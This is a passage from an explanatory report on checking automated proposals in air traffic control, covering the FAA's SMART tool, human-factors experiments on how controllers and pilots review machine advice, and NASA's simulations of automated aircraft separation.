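The controllers were new to the sector and the system, which probably made their performance worse under both arrangements. The trial did not cover traffic above 80 per cent of capacity, bad weather, military activity, neighbouring sectors that also had one controller, or tool failure. Tool failure would be the hardest to address in a safety case, because a single controller would lose the conflict highlighting while handling traffic that normally occupies two people. The evidence on workload is mixed. Controllers answered workload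 prompts faster when alone, in 6.6 seconds on average instead of 8.3, but rated their workload slightly higher in questionnaires.

### SMART

The FAA now uses software to propose route changes across the United States. It introduced Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main Washington-area airports, and extended it on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes a platform that combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights.

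SMART advises on traffic flow, while the sector controller still has to keep aircraft apart. For example, it might forecast that too many flights will reach a sector at five o'clock and suggest rerouting some of them. A poor recommendation could cause delays or overload another sector, and overload can threaten safety indirectly, but SMART does not send crews a clearance to climb through another aircraft's level.

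Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. If they want to reroute a flight already in the air, a controller normally has to give the crew the new clearance.

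Local controllers decide whether to accept a suggestion, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Their decision matters because a manager who accepts a plan for a whole facility has not performed sector validation. The manager may know that a sector is short of staff without knowing that its executive controller has just turned IVB995 to avoid another flight.

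By 10 November the FAA had used SMART to help reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of the more than 45,000 the agency handles daily. Even if none of the 180 had run into a problem, the problem rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent under the 3/*n* rule. The savings are good evidence that some recommendations were useful, but they give little information about rare errors.

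The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, complained that the FAA had not consulted it on the tool's design, testing or introduction. Twenty-five lawmakers asked for a pause in October, and asked how the FAA had tested the tool for safety and trained staff to use it. House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that one sceptic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, was partly reassured after speaking to the head of the FAA.

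The FAA replied that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, that its specialists validate the output and that controllers have the final say. This addresses the fear that software might start directing aircraft, but not how well the specialists and controllers can judge a recommendation. According to Pope, the 10 November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The union's complaint matters in practice because controllers in the 2009 simulation needed credible routes and stated reasons, which a designer could easily overlook without asking them.

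The problems each person can catch depend largely on the information they can see. The table shows this for a SMART recommendation that leads to a new route for an airborne flight.

| Who reviews it | Errors they could catch | Errors they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington | A missing data feed or an implausible forecast | A problem inside one sector |
| National command centre | A clash with plans for another region | Recent instructions to individual flights |
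| Local managers | A sector that is short of staff or already full | A conflict between two aircraft |
| Sector controller | Nearby traffic, spoken agreements, a pilot's limits | A wrong forecast for airspace far ahead |
| Crew | Too little fuel, or a storm on the new route | Most other traffic |

The reviews by the specialists, the command centre and the local managers are not fully independent. All three may rely on the same wrong weather forecast, and each might check the route less carefully because the others are checking it too.

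Earlier approvals also go out of date. If a recommendation takes 20 minutes to pass from Washington to the sector, an airliner flies about 160 miles in that time, and the controller may have changed its level or heading. The specialists may still be right about congestion, but the sector controller has to check the route against the sector's current traffic.

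## Experiments on how well people check machine proposals

A controller who reviews a machine-generated clearance can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a bad proposal exposes the aircraft to a hazard. Rejecting a good one wastes time and means the controller needs a replacement, which may be worse. It is easy to avoid one mistake by making the other more often, for example by rejecting every proposal so that no bad one is approved.

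Researchers need to measure both how often people accept bad proposals and how often they reject good ones. A controller who rejected every fourth proposal without reading it would stop about a quarter of the bad ones, and researchers who counted only those would record a detection rate of 25 per cent for someone who had checked nothing. Most experiments have studied only one of these two errors.

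### Pilots who consented to faulty clearances

One of the experiments closest to controller validation used pilots as the reviewers. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while answering air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, caused either by the clearance or by how the cockpit automation carried it out. The pilots had to consent before the automation acted, so they had a chance to stop every error.

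The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. Some kinds of conflict were harder to see than others. In an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), Olson and Sarter distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance breaks a rule or another limit on the flight, or it makes no sense for the aircraft's current state, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unwanted way.

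Pilots did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the crew to meet those limits, but pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

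Olson attributes this to how pilots monitor highly automated cockpits. They no longer scan all their instruments, but look at particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This works well for noticing that an expected change has failed to appear, but pilots can easily miss an additional change. Similarly, a controller reviewing a shortcut might confirm that the new route leads to the right point but overlook that the message also removes an altitude restriction further along.

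Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that loaded data link clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot panel. These pilots were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. They had lost track of their altitude, so when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

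A pilot who enters the altitude by hand has to read the number and has a good opportunity to compare it with the altimeter. Automatic loading removes that opportunity, and controllers could lose a similar one. Currently, the executive controller chooses the level for IVB995 from a menu, so they have to think at least briefly about which level is right. If the program fills in the level and the executive only presses "accept", the formal check remains, but the executive no longer has to think of a level.

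*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same problem, also found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to poor detection. Pilots who trust the controller presumably question clearances less. The effect of low trust in automation is more surprising. Pilots who distrust automation may use it less and so have a weaker idea of what it will do, though this is a guess.

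### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

Experiments with controllers have mostly tested aids that point out conflicts but leave the choice of clearance to the controller. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments in which experienced, fully qualified controllers handled simulated traffic under Free Flight, a concept that lets pilots choose more of their own routes. The aid worked reliably in one experiment and made errors in the other.

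The reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When the imperfect aid erred, they detected a particular conflict less well than when they worked without any aid. This suggests that they searched less thoroughly with the aid, because otherwise they should have found the conflict about as often as they did by hand.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested controllers in a simulation where some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect.

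The controllers also felt more confident about managing without the aid when it was imperfect, so they seem to have realised that it was unreliable, but their performance still suffered. Someone who knows that an aid is sometimes wrong has to work out which advice is wrong, and that takes as much effort as doing the task.

Rovira and Parasuraman compared an aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to give false alarms. Performance was slightly worse with the aid that missed conflicts, although this was only a marginal statistical trend. The distinction between misses and false alarms matters for clearances because controllers can approve or reject only what the program proposes. If the program fails to detect that IVB995 and DJK0905 will conflict, it proposes nothing, and the approval rule gives no protection. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence on how often controllers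 notice that an instruction is missing.

When controllers do not have to approve instructions, their remaining job is to monitor the traffic. The wiki article *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarises an experiment that Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2001. Fourteen certified controllers either controlled the traffic or only monitored it, with moderate and heavy traffic in each role. In heavy traffic, they took almost twice as long to detect a conflict when monitoring. In the earlier example, a controller had about a minute to notice IVB995 leaving level 340 and act by radio, so a delay of half a minute would use up much of that time.

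### Complacency and loss of situation awareness

One explanation for these results is *complacency*, which means that people check reliable automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On this account, an executive controller who has a radio call to answer and a proposal to approve will tend to give the call more attention, because the last 500 proposals were right.

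A brief check can be sensible for any single proposal. If one in 10,000 is bad, a controller who glances at each one and turns to other traffic will be right 9,999 times. But each uneventful approval gives the controller another reason to look less closely, and nothing corrects the habit until a bad proposal gets through.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, understanding its significance and predicting what will happen next. A controller who has lost it may not notice what is wrong with a bad proposal, even when reviewing it. Researchers can measure situation awareness by asking participants about the traffic during a simulation, or infer its loss from errors such as following wrong advice.

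Complacency and loss of situation awareness would affect the climb of IVB995 differently. A complacent executive still knows that DJK0905 will cross at 360, but approves the climb to 380 without reading the number. An executive who has lost situation awareness reads "380" carefully but has forgotten about DJK0905, so the level seems reasonable. A larger font or a compulsory pause might help the complacent executive, but the one who has forgotten DJK0905 needs a display that shows it.

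Psychologists have also found that people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if they were given it, which is called the generation effect. To work out that IVB995 must stop at 340, a controller has to think about the crossing aircraft, which makes it easier to remember. A controller can approve the computer's "340" without thinking about that aircraft, and may therefore have trouble when the program fails and they have to take over, even if every proposal they approved was correct.

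Controllers' skills can also fade over years of approving solutions, because they get less practice finding solutions themselves and eventually have less experience to judge proposals against. Experiments that last a few hours cannot measure this decline.

### More automation and harder failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from several fields to see how the amount of automation affects performance. They divided automated work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it covered more stages or later ones, or did more of the work within a stage.

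For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results from worst to best, and gave tied ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
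|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people generally performed better in routine conditions and worse after the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result just missed statistical significance and the situation awareness result barely reached it, so neither is strong evidence by itself.

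The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured this, so the figure needs more support.

In air traffic control, software that highlights DJK0905 as a conflict analyses information, while software that proposes "climb 340" chooses an action, even if the executive controller must approve it. If the boundary between analysing and choosing is as important as Onnasch and colleagues suggest, much of the loss could appear as soon as a program starts making proposals, even if controllers must approve them. They recommend keeping people somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions where having to take over from the automation is a serious concern. Approving a proposal keeps the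 controller involved, but less than choosing the flight level does.

The meta-analysis is also limited as evidence about checking. Its measure of performance after a failure covers complete breakdowns, when people had to do the task by hand, and these are easier to notice than a proposal for the wrong level. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three. The 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, one of the 18, scored zero on every measure, although controllers had detected one conflict less well with the imperfect aid. That conflict may have counted for little once the analysts merged several measures into one ranking.

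Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex industrial work, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so they would rather build up knowledge from observations in realistic settings. Their objection is strongest against a safety case that applies a number from a student experiment to a control room. The general finding that people can struggle to take over from automation is less vulnerable to it, because that finding also appears in experiments with professional pilots and controllers.

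### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers have also run experiments on why controllers reject good proposals. One possible reason is that the machine solves problems in an unfamiliar way. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines its title term as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's. For example, one controller may prefer to turn an aircraft behind another, while a colleague would turn the other aircraft. Both solutions can be safe, but each may look odd to a controller who prefers the other.

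In MUFASA, a project within the European SESAR programme, Westin and his colleagues tested how controllers respond to machine proposals. They needed proposals that matched a particular controller's own decisions. Instead of building a program to imitate each controller, they recorded the controllers' solutions and presented them as the machine's advice.

1. Sixteen experienced controllers worked through simulated traffic without advice. Each met the same conflict four times without knowing it.
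2. The researchers analysed the solutions to find each controller's usual style.
3. In a later simulation, the same controllers received advice that seemed to come from a computer. Half of it replayed their own solutions, and half replayed a colleague's contrasting but safe ones.
4. The controllers accepted or rejected each proposal and rated how far they agreed with it.

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the traffic and whether the system used management by consent or management by exception. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 per cent.

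Since the controllers had chosen these solutions themselves, a mismatch in style can't easily explain the rejections. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, therefore tested whether controllers disliked advice from a machine, failed to understand it on the display, or solved the same conflict differently on different occasions.

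Dislike of machines explained little of how controllers responded to advice in one simulation. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a person or to automation. In questionnaires, they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the attribution made no difference to what they did in the simulation. Five people are too few to exclude a small effect.

Inconsistency is a more promising explanation. Westin analysed how controllers in all three experiments had solved repeated conflicts by hand. Individual controllers were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to pass in front of or behind another aircraft and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent in details such as whether to turn left or right and the exact heading. A controller could therefore reject a replay because a turn that had seemed right earlier no longer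 did.

Controllers also disagreed with one another about how to solve the conflicts, so even a program that always chose the most popular solution would look wrong to many of them. For a safety case, a rejection therefore doesn't show that the proposal was dangerous, because the controller may have had another safe solution in mind.

Rejecting a safe solution in favour of another safe one might waste only a few seconds. But if controllers reject 23.8 per cent of good proposals, and one replacement in 10,000 is hazardous, they create about 24 hazardous situations per million proposals. That is slightly more than the 20 per million that the earlier calculation assumed checking would cause. MUFASA did not measure the error rate in replacements, and one in 10,000 is an invented figure, but it shows how a small rate could matter when rejections are common.

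### Matched solutions and explanations

Designers could try to reduce unnecessary rejections by explaining proposals better. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* describes an experiment in which nine trainee controllers used two versions of a display called the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram shows which manoeuvres would lead to a conflict. The simpler version showed a band of headings, while the second showed triangular zones that made it clearer how each conflict arose from the surrounding aircraft.

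With the clearer display, the trainees understood the triangles better and began to solve more conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together. This complicated the test of strategic conformance, because the researchers had recorded the "matching" solutions with the simpler display, and the same trainee might prefer a different solution with the clearer one. The trainees accepted matching solutions slightly more often overall, but combining a matching solution with the clearer display had no additional effect.

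What a program learns from a controller's past choices may therefore become outdated, because its own display may change how the controller chooses. MAHALO, another SESAR project, used machine learning to study matching and explanation. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) describe how the team built a hybrid machine learning system to detect and resolve conflicts, along with a real-time simulator and an experimental display. Such a system could generate matched advice for new traffic, which MUFASA's recordings could not.

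Matching can help a controller check a plan quickly and makes them more likely to accept a good one, but it could also make them more likely to accept a bad one. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. MUFASA's controllers responded faster to their own solutions. They may have seen at once that the plan was safe, or they may have recognised it and stopped checking. The experiment cannot show which, because all the proposals were workable.

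A matched program could also copy a controller's mistakes. If an executive tends to overestimate how fast heavy aircraft climb, a program that has learned from that executive may propose climbs that are too tight, and the executive will find them reasonable. The controller and the program then share a fault, much as they do when both rely on the same wrong radar data. The executive would find a contrasting solution harder to accept, but it might make them think again.

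Explanations raise a similar difficulty. If the program displays "DJK0905 crosses at 360", the executive can compare this with the radar and spot a mistake, but if it displays only a smooth line around the conflict, a wrong plan may look as convincing as a right one. A useful test would mix safe and unsafe proposals and measure whether explanations help controllers tell them apart, because a rise in acceptance alone could include more unsafe proposals.

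### When people catch more errors and when they miss them

Time pressure made the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment worse at finding conflicts. According to research that Olson reviews, people in a hurry use less information, give more weight to what seems most important and tend to settle on one strategy. A 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, is a serious example. The crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late change of approach, and a wrong entry in the flight computer turned the aircraft almost 180 degrees off course. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft later hit a mountain.

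A countdown to automatic sending would put controllers under time pressure. Studies of change blindness, people's failure to notice visible changes, suggest that someone who has not noticed a change within 5 to 10 seconds will probably miss it. Extending a countdown from 20 to 40 seconds may therefore help less than making the proposal easier to notice. Neither of the two controllers at Colombo noticed a conflict warning that was on their screen for 12 seconds.

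Heavy traffic has a similar effect because other aircraft compete for attention. Light traffic can also make monitoring worse. Olson describes the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with people performing best under a moderate load and monitoring less well when bored. A provider might choose a quiet night for its first unchecked clearances because few aircraft are close together, but the controller watching them may not be at their most alert.

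Rare errors create a problem for both people and warning software. Suppose a program makes one bad proposal in 1,000, and a separate checker flags 95 per cent of bad proposals but also 2 per cent of good ones. Among 100,000 proposals, the checker would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998. Although it seems accurate, only about one in 22 of its warnings would be real.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the alarms altogether (the "cry-wolf effect"). It cites earlier work showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but then more bad proposals pass without a warning.

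The display can determine whether a careful person finds the error. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. It is therefore useful to split the chance of detection into two parts:

chance of detection = chance of looking in the right place × chance of noticing once there

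If 60 per cent of controllers look at the crossing traffic (an invented figure) and 75 per cent of those notice the conflict, the overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent. A clearer display could raise the chance of noticing to 95 per cent, but the overall rate would still be 57 per cent. To do better, the designer would have to place the crossing aircraft next to the proposal, so that controllers look at both together. The 75 per cent comes from pilots using a badly designed page, so the rate for controllers using their own screens could be very different.

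### Which numbers a safety case could use

A provider that wants to estimate how likely controllers are to catch a faulty machine proposal can choose from several published figures, including some from studies described earlier. The table shows what each figure measures.

| Result | What it measures | Use as a detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers corrected about half of failed speech recognition entries | Errors caught on screen, mostly within a ten-second limit | Rough guide for a similar display |
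| About three-quarters of pilots who opened the right page saw an error | Noticing after looking in the right place | Only one part of the probability |
| Controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions | Rejection of workable proposals | None |
| Controllers rejected 10 of 229 route requests in NASA's 2010 simulation | Rejection of all proposals, good or bad | None |
| More automation had a correlation of −0.34 with performance after a breakdown | The direction of an effect | None |

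The speech recognition result is the most direct evidence, but the task differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the figure. The controllers had just spoken the clearance, so they knew exactly what should appear on the screen, which should make an error easier to find than one in a machine's plan. But a wrong entry could not send an aircraft to the wrong level, so they had less reason to look carefully.

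Rejection rates are easy for providers to collect in service, but they are a poor measure of how well controllers catch bad proposals. Suppose controllers reject 23.8 per cent of good proposals and 80 per cent of bad ones, and one proposal in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would reject nearly 23,800 good ones and 80 bad ones, so only about one rejection in 300 would have stopped a hazard. If detection of bad proposals then fell from 80 to 40 per cent, total rejections would fall by only 40, too few for a provider watching that total to notice.

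To measure detection, researchers have to insert many proposals that they know are bad. If 15 of 30 controllers catch an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 31 to 69 per cent. Olson and Sarter tested 30 pilots on eight conflicts, so each conflict gave at most 30 independent results, and the pilots flew under different conditions. An average over all eight would depend heavily on which conflicts the researchers chose.

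The inserted errors are also much more common than real ones. Every descent in Olson and Sarter's experiment contained a conflict. If a controller reviews 40 proposals an hour and one in 1,000 is bad, a bad one appears about every 25 hours, and observing 30 would take 750 hours. At the earlier example's rate of 10 bad proposals per million, the interval would be 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. No ordinary experiment can reproduce errors this rare, so laboratory detection rates probably overstate how often controllers would catch an error they see once a year.

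Other features of simulators can make people perform worse than they would at work. Participants often have only a short time to learn a new tool, and they know that no passengers are at risk. MUFASA's controllers handled more traffic than usual and could resolve conflicts only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. Its rejection rate may therefore not apply to climbs such as IVB995's, where a controller would usually stop the aircraft at a lower level.

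A provider can handle some of this uncertainty by assuming a cautious value for the share of mistakes controllers catch, but which value is cautious depends on what the provider is trying to justify. If it relies on controllers to catch an immature program's mistakes, it should assume they catch few, perhaps fewer than in the worst experimental result. If it wants to remove the check, it should assume they catch many, because a low value would make the check look less useful than it is.

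If a program rarely proposes anything unsafe, the share of unsafe proposals that controllers catch matters less than the harm that checking does. These experiments did not measure that harm. Researchers could estimate it by giving controllers only safe proposals, with and without a duty to approve them, and comparing how often the controllers lost separation or missed a conflict elsewhere in the sector.

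## NASA's simulations of automated separation

If a controller's check takes time and still misses errors, a computer could separate the aircraft itself and call a controller only when it needs help. Heinz Erzberger, a scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, proposed this in 2001 as the Automated Airspace Concept, later called the Advanced Airspace Concept. NASA later simulated it with current and retired controllers, sometimes with more than three times the number of aircraft a sector normally holds. The computer sent ordinary clearances without a controller's approval several minutes before a conflict, so these simulations are closer to the case of IVB995 than TCAS II is.

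### The Advanced Airspace Concept

Automated separation was meant to fit more flights into the same airspace. One controller can keep track of only so many aircraft, so the FAA limits how many can be in each sector at once. The limit was 18 in the sectors NASA used. In *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (2006), Erzberger expected that traffic could grow substantially if controllers no longer had to approve the instructions that keep aircraft apart.

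The concept uses two programs on the ground. The Autoresolver handles conflicts from about 20 minutes to two minutes ahead. It works out a *resolution*, a complete new path that avoids the other aircraft and rejoins the original route. The Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) handles conflicts that the Autoresolver missed or could not resolve. It has no time to work out a complete path, so it sends a turn that should keep the aircraft apart for a few minutes. Erzberger and Heere explained in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* (2008) that TSAFE would take over automatically once a loss of separation was close enough, with TCAS as a third layer.

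Data link carries the new path to the cockpit. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Integrated Datalink and Automation-Based Strategic Trajectory Concept* (2007), Mueller connected NASA's ground software to a Boeing 747-400 simulator with a real flight computer. A new path, including the return to the original route, needed only one or two standard message elements. The crew nominally had two minutes to review and accept it, and did not have to type it in. For most resolutions, the crew's review would be the only human check.

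In *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, Prevot, Mercer and colleagues describe how crews could also request a change, which the ground computer would approve by itself if it found no conflict. Today's American ground system never approves requests by itself.

### How the algorithm finds a resolution

Suppose IVB995 and DJK0905 are both cruising at flight level 360 and their paths cross. The version of the program that Erzberger described in 2006 goes through these steps.

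1. A conflict detector predicts that the two aircraft will lose separation in eight minutes. The program leaves more distant conflicts alone because too many of them turn out to be false alarms.
2. The program identifies the type of conflict. Erzberger lists 12 main types, eight of which involve an aircraft nearing its destination.
3. The type determines which aircraft to move first and which manoeuvres to try, in order. For two cruising aircraft, the first choice is a climb of 1,000 feet.
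4. The program calculates the full path, allowing for wind and the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft cannot fly it, the program goes to the next manoeuvre.
5. The detector compares the new path with those of all other aircraft nearby for the next 12 minutes. The path must remove the original conflict without creating another.
6. If the path passes, the ground system sends it, and updates its stored route when the crew reply WILCO. If not, the program tries the next manoeuvre.

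For two cruising aircraft, the program first tries five other levels for each, two above and three below. It then tries up to 32 turns for each, and finally six speed changes for each. That makes up to 86 possibilities, but the program usually finds a solution in fewer than five tries. It starts with levels because changing level caused less delay than turning in fast simulations.

If the program finds no solution, it tries again every two minutes. On the last attempt it accepts a path that is clear for only five minutes, and if that also fails, it passes the conflict to TSAFE.

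The algorithm handles a climb slightly differently from the two controllers in the original example. If IVB995 is climbing to flight level 380 and DJK0905 is cruising at 360, the algorithm holds IVB995 at 350, the highest level that keeps them apart. IVB995 resumes its climb one minute after it is clear of the other aircraft. The planner controller chose 340, which left an extra 1,000 feet in case either aircraft did something unexpected. The algorithm's choice uses less fuel but depends more on an accurate prediction.

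### Which resolutions went out unchecked

Homola, Martin and colleagues, in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, give the limits that NASA used in its main simulation, in 2010. The computer looked for a resolution when a conflict was less than ten but more than three minutes away. It sent the resolution without a controller if all of the following held:

- the heading changed by 60 degrees or less;
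- the altitude changed by less than 2,200 feet;
- the speed changed by 50 knots or less.

If the computer found no resolution, or found one that exceeded any of these limits, a yellow box appeared beside the conflict on the controller's screen. The controller could then adjust the resolution, ask for another, design one by hand or use the radio. Homola and colleagues list no limit on delay, but a 2012 follow-up set one at 90 seconds.

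| Situation in the 2010 simulation | Who sent the instruction |
|---|---|
| Conflict 3 to 10 minutes away, resolution within the limits | Computer |
| Conflict 3 to 10 minutes away, resolution outside the limits or none found | Controller |
| Conflict still unresolved two minutes before a loss of separation | Computer, as a turn |
| Return to the route after such a turn | Controller |
| Detour around a storm, or a change to meet an arrival time | Controller |
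| Transfer to the next sector's frequency | Computer |

In the example with both aircraft at 360, suppose level 370 is free. The resolution moves IVB995 by 1,000 feet, so the computer sends it and the controller only sees that it has gone. Now suppose other traffic blocks 370, 380, 350 and 340, and the first level that works is 330. That is a change of 3,000 feet, so the computer refers it to the controller. (This follows the order of trials from 2006, which the later software may have changed.)

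The delay limit works the same way. An airliner flying 8 nautical miles a minute takes 75 seconds to cover an extra 10 miles, so under the 2012 rules the computer could send a detour that long. A 15-mile detour takes about 112 seconds and would go to the controller.

These limits are based on how far a resolution departs from the flight's plan rather than how likely it is to be wrong, so they are poor at catching dangerous errors. If the computer has the wrong height for a nearby aircraft, a climb of 1,000 feet can cause a conflict just as a descent of 3,000 feet can, but only the descent is sent to a controller. The limits do protect airlines from costly detours and controllers from drastic changes. To catch dangerous errors, it would make more sense to refer resolutions that depend on uncertain predictions, such as those involving a climbing aircraft.

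### Four afternoons in 2010

An August 2007 study compared manual, partly automatic and fully automatic conflict resolution at one, two and three times normal traffic, using four retired controllers and five students (Homola, 2008). It tested only part of a controller's job. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) examined whether controllers could work this way routinely, with storms, arrival schedules and shift changes.

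The 2010 simulation covered eight sectors at flight level 290 and above, four each from the Kansas City and Indianapolis centres. The participants were recently retired controllers and FAA supervisors still qualified to work radar positions. After three days of training, they worked four three-hour runs on consecutive afternoons. Each sector had one controller, who worked for an hour, handed over to a colleague and took a half-hour break. Every aircraft had data link and broadcast its position, and pilots cleared in advance for their climbs and descents did not need a separate instruction for each.

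| Run | Aircraft in the scenario | Most aircraft in one sector | Aircraft-minutes in storms if nobody rerouted | Actual aircraft-minutes in storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer arrivals, shrinking storms | 2,216 | 48 | 329 | 45 |
| Fewer arrivals, growing storms | 2,216 | 51 | 502 | 144 |
| More arrivals, shrinking storms | 3,060 | 60 | 233 | 51 |
| More arrivals, growing storms | 3,060 | 62 | 664 | 325 |

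Sectors averaged 19 to 29 aircraft, depending on the run and the hour. Storms covered up to 27 per cent of the worst-affected sector. Even 20 per cent coverage made about half a sector unusable.

Controllers handled shrinking storms well but not growing ones. They used a forecast in which each storm moved in a straight line and kept its shape, but the simulated storms changed shape and direction every six minutes, so a detour that looked clear could lead into a storm. In the hardest run, aircraft spent almost half as many minutes in storms as they would have without rerouting.

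Flights stayed efficient despite the traffic. On average, they flew less than one extra mile, and those with a scheduled arrival time reached the controllers' delivery points six to eight seconds late.

### Conflicts that the computer found too late

Aircraft lost separation 42 times in the 12 hours. Prevot and colleagues counted a loss when two aircraft were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 800 feet apart vertically for at least 12 seconds. In 34 of the 42 cases, the aircraft came within 4.5 miles of each other. The researchers had written 1,450 losses into the scenarios, so the computer and controllers together prevented the great majority.

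The 42 losses of separation are still too many to show that the system was safe. With 24 aircraft in an average sector, the eight sectors handled roughly 2,300 flight hours, which gives about 18,000 losses per million flight hours. That is above even the 10,000 that the European scheme allows for conflicts left over from planning. The comparison is harsh, because the scenarios contained far more conflicts than ordinary traffic. Aircraft also lost separation in NASA's simulation of multi-sector planning.

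The causes matter more here than the total number of losses. Researchers reviewed recordings of each loss of separation and could assign it more than one cause. The last column gives a judgement of whether a controller who had to approve the computer's instructions might have prevented the loss.

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses | Could approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer detected the conflict late or not at all | 64% | Rarely, as there was little or nothing to approve |
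| A new conflict followed an automatic turn | 24% | Only with an answer within seconds |
| A planned path or resolution was inadequate | 19% | Possibly |
| Controller and computer acted on the same conflict in conflicting ways | 12% | Probably |
| The controller made an error | 12% | No |
| The people playing pilots made a mistake | 5% | No |

Homola and colleagues found that none of the losses of separation had begun as a conflict the computer detected at least three minutes ahead. This is encouraging evidence for the Autoresolver, but it doesn't mean every planned resolution was good, because a new path can solve one conflict and create a second that the computer detects only at the last moment.

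Most of the conflicts that the computer detected late involved a climbing or descending aircraft. It detected 1,983 conflicts between aircraft in level flight, 7 per cent of them with less than three minutes' warning. Of the 836 conflicts in which at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, it detected 27 per cent that late. How fast an aircraft climbs depends on its weight, the wind and how the crew fly it, so the computer can easily be wrong about when it will pass a given level. In one case an aircraft began descending earlier than predicted, across the paths of two others at different heights.

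For such conflicts, the computer sent a turn to one or both aircraft two minutes before the predicted loss of separation. It sent 508 turns, most of them under 60 degrees. In 22 of the 42 losses, a turn either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. After a turn, the aircraft flew straight ahead with no route to its destination, and the controller had to design one. Until then, the aircraft could enter another conflict, which might trigger another turn. The computer could check only five minutes ahead along the new heading.

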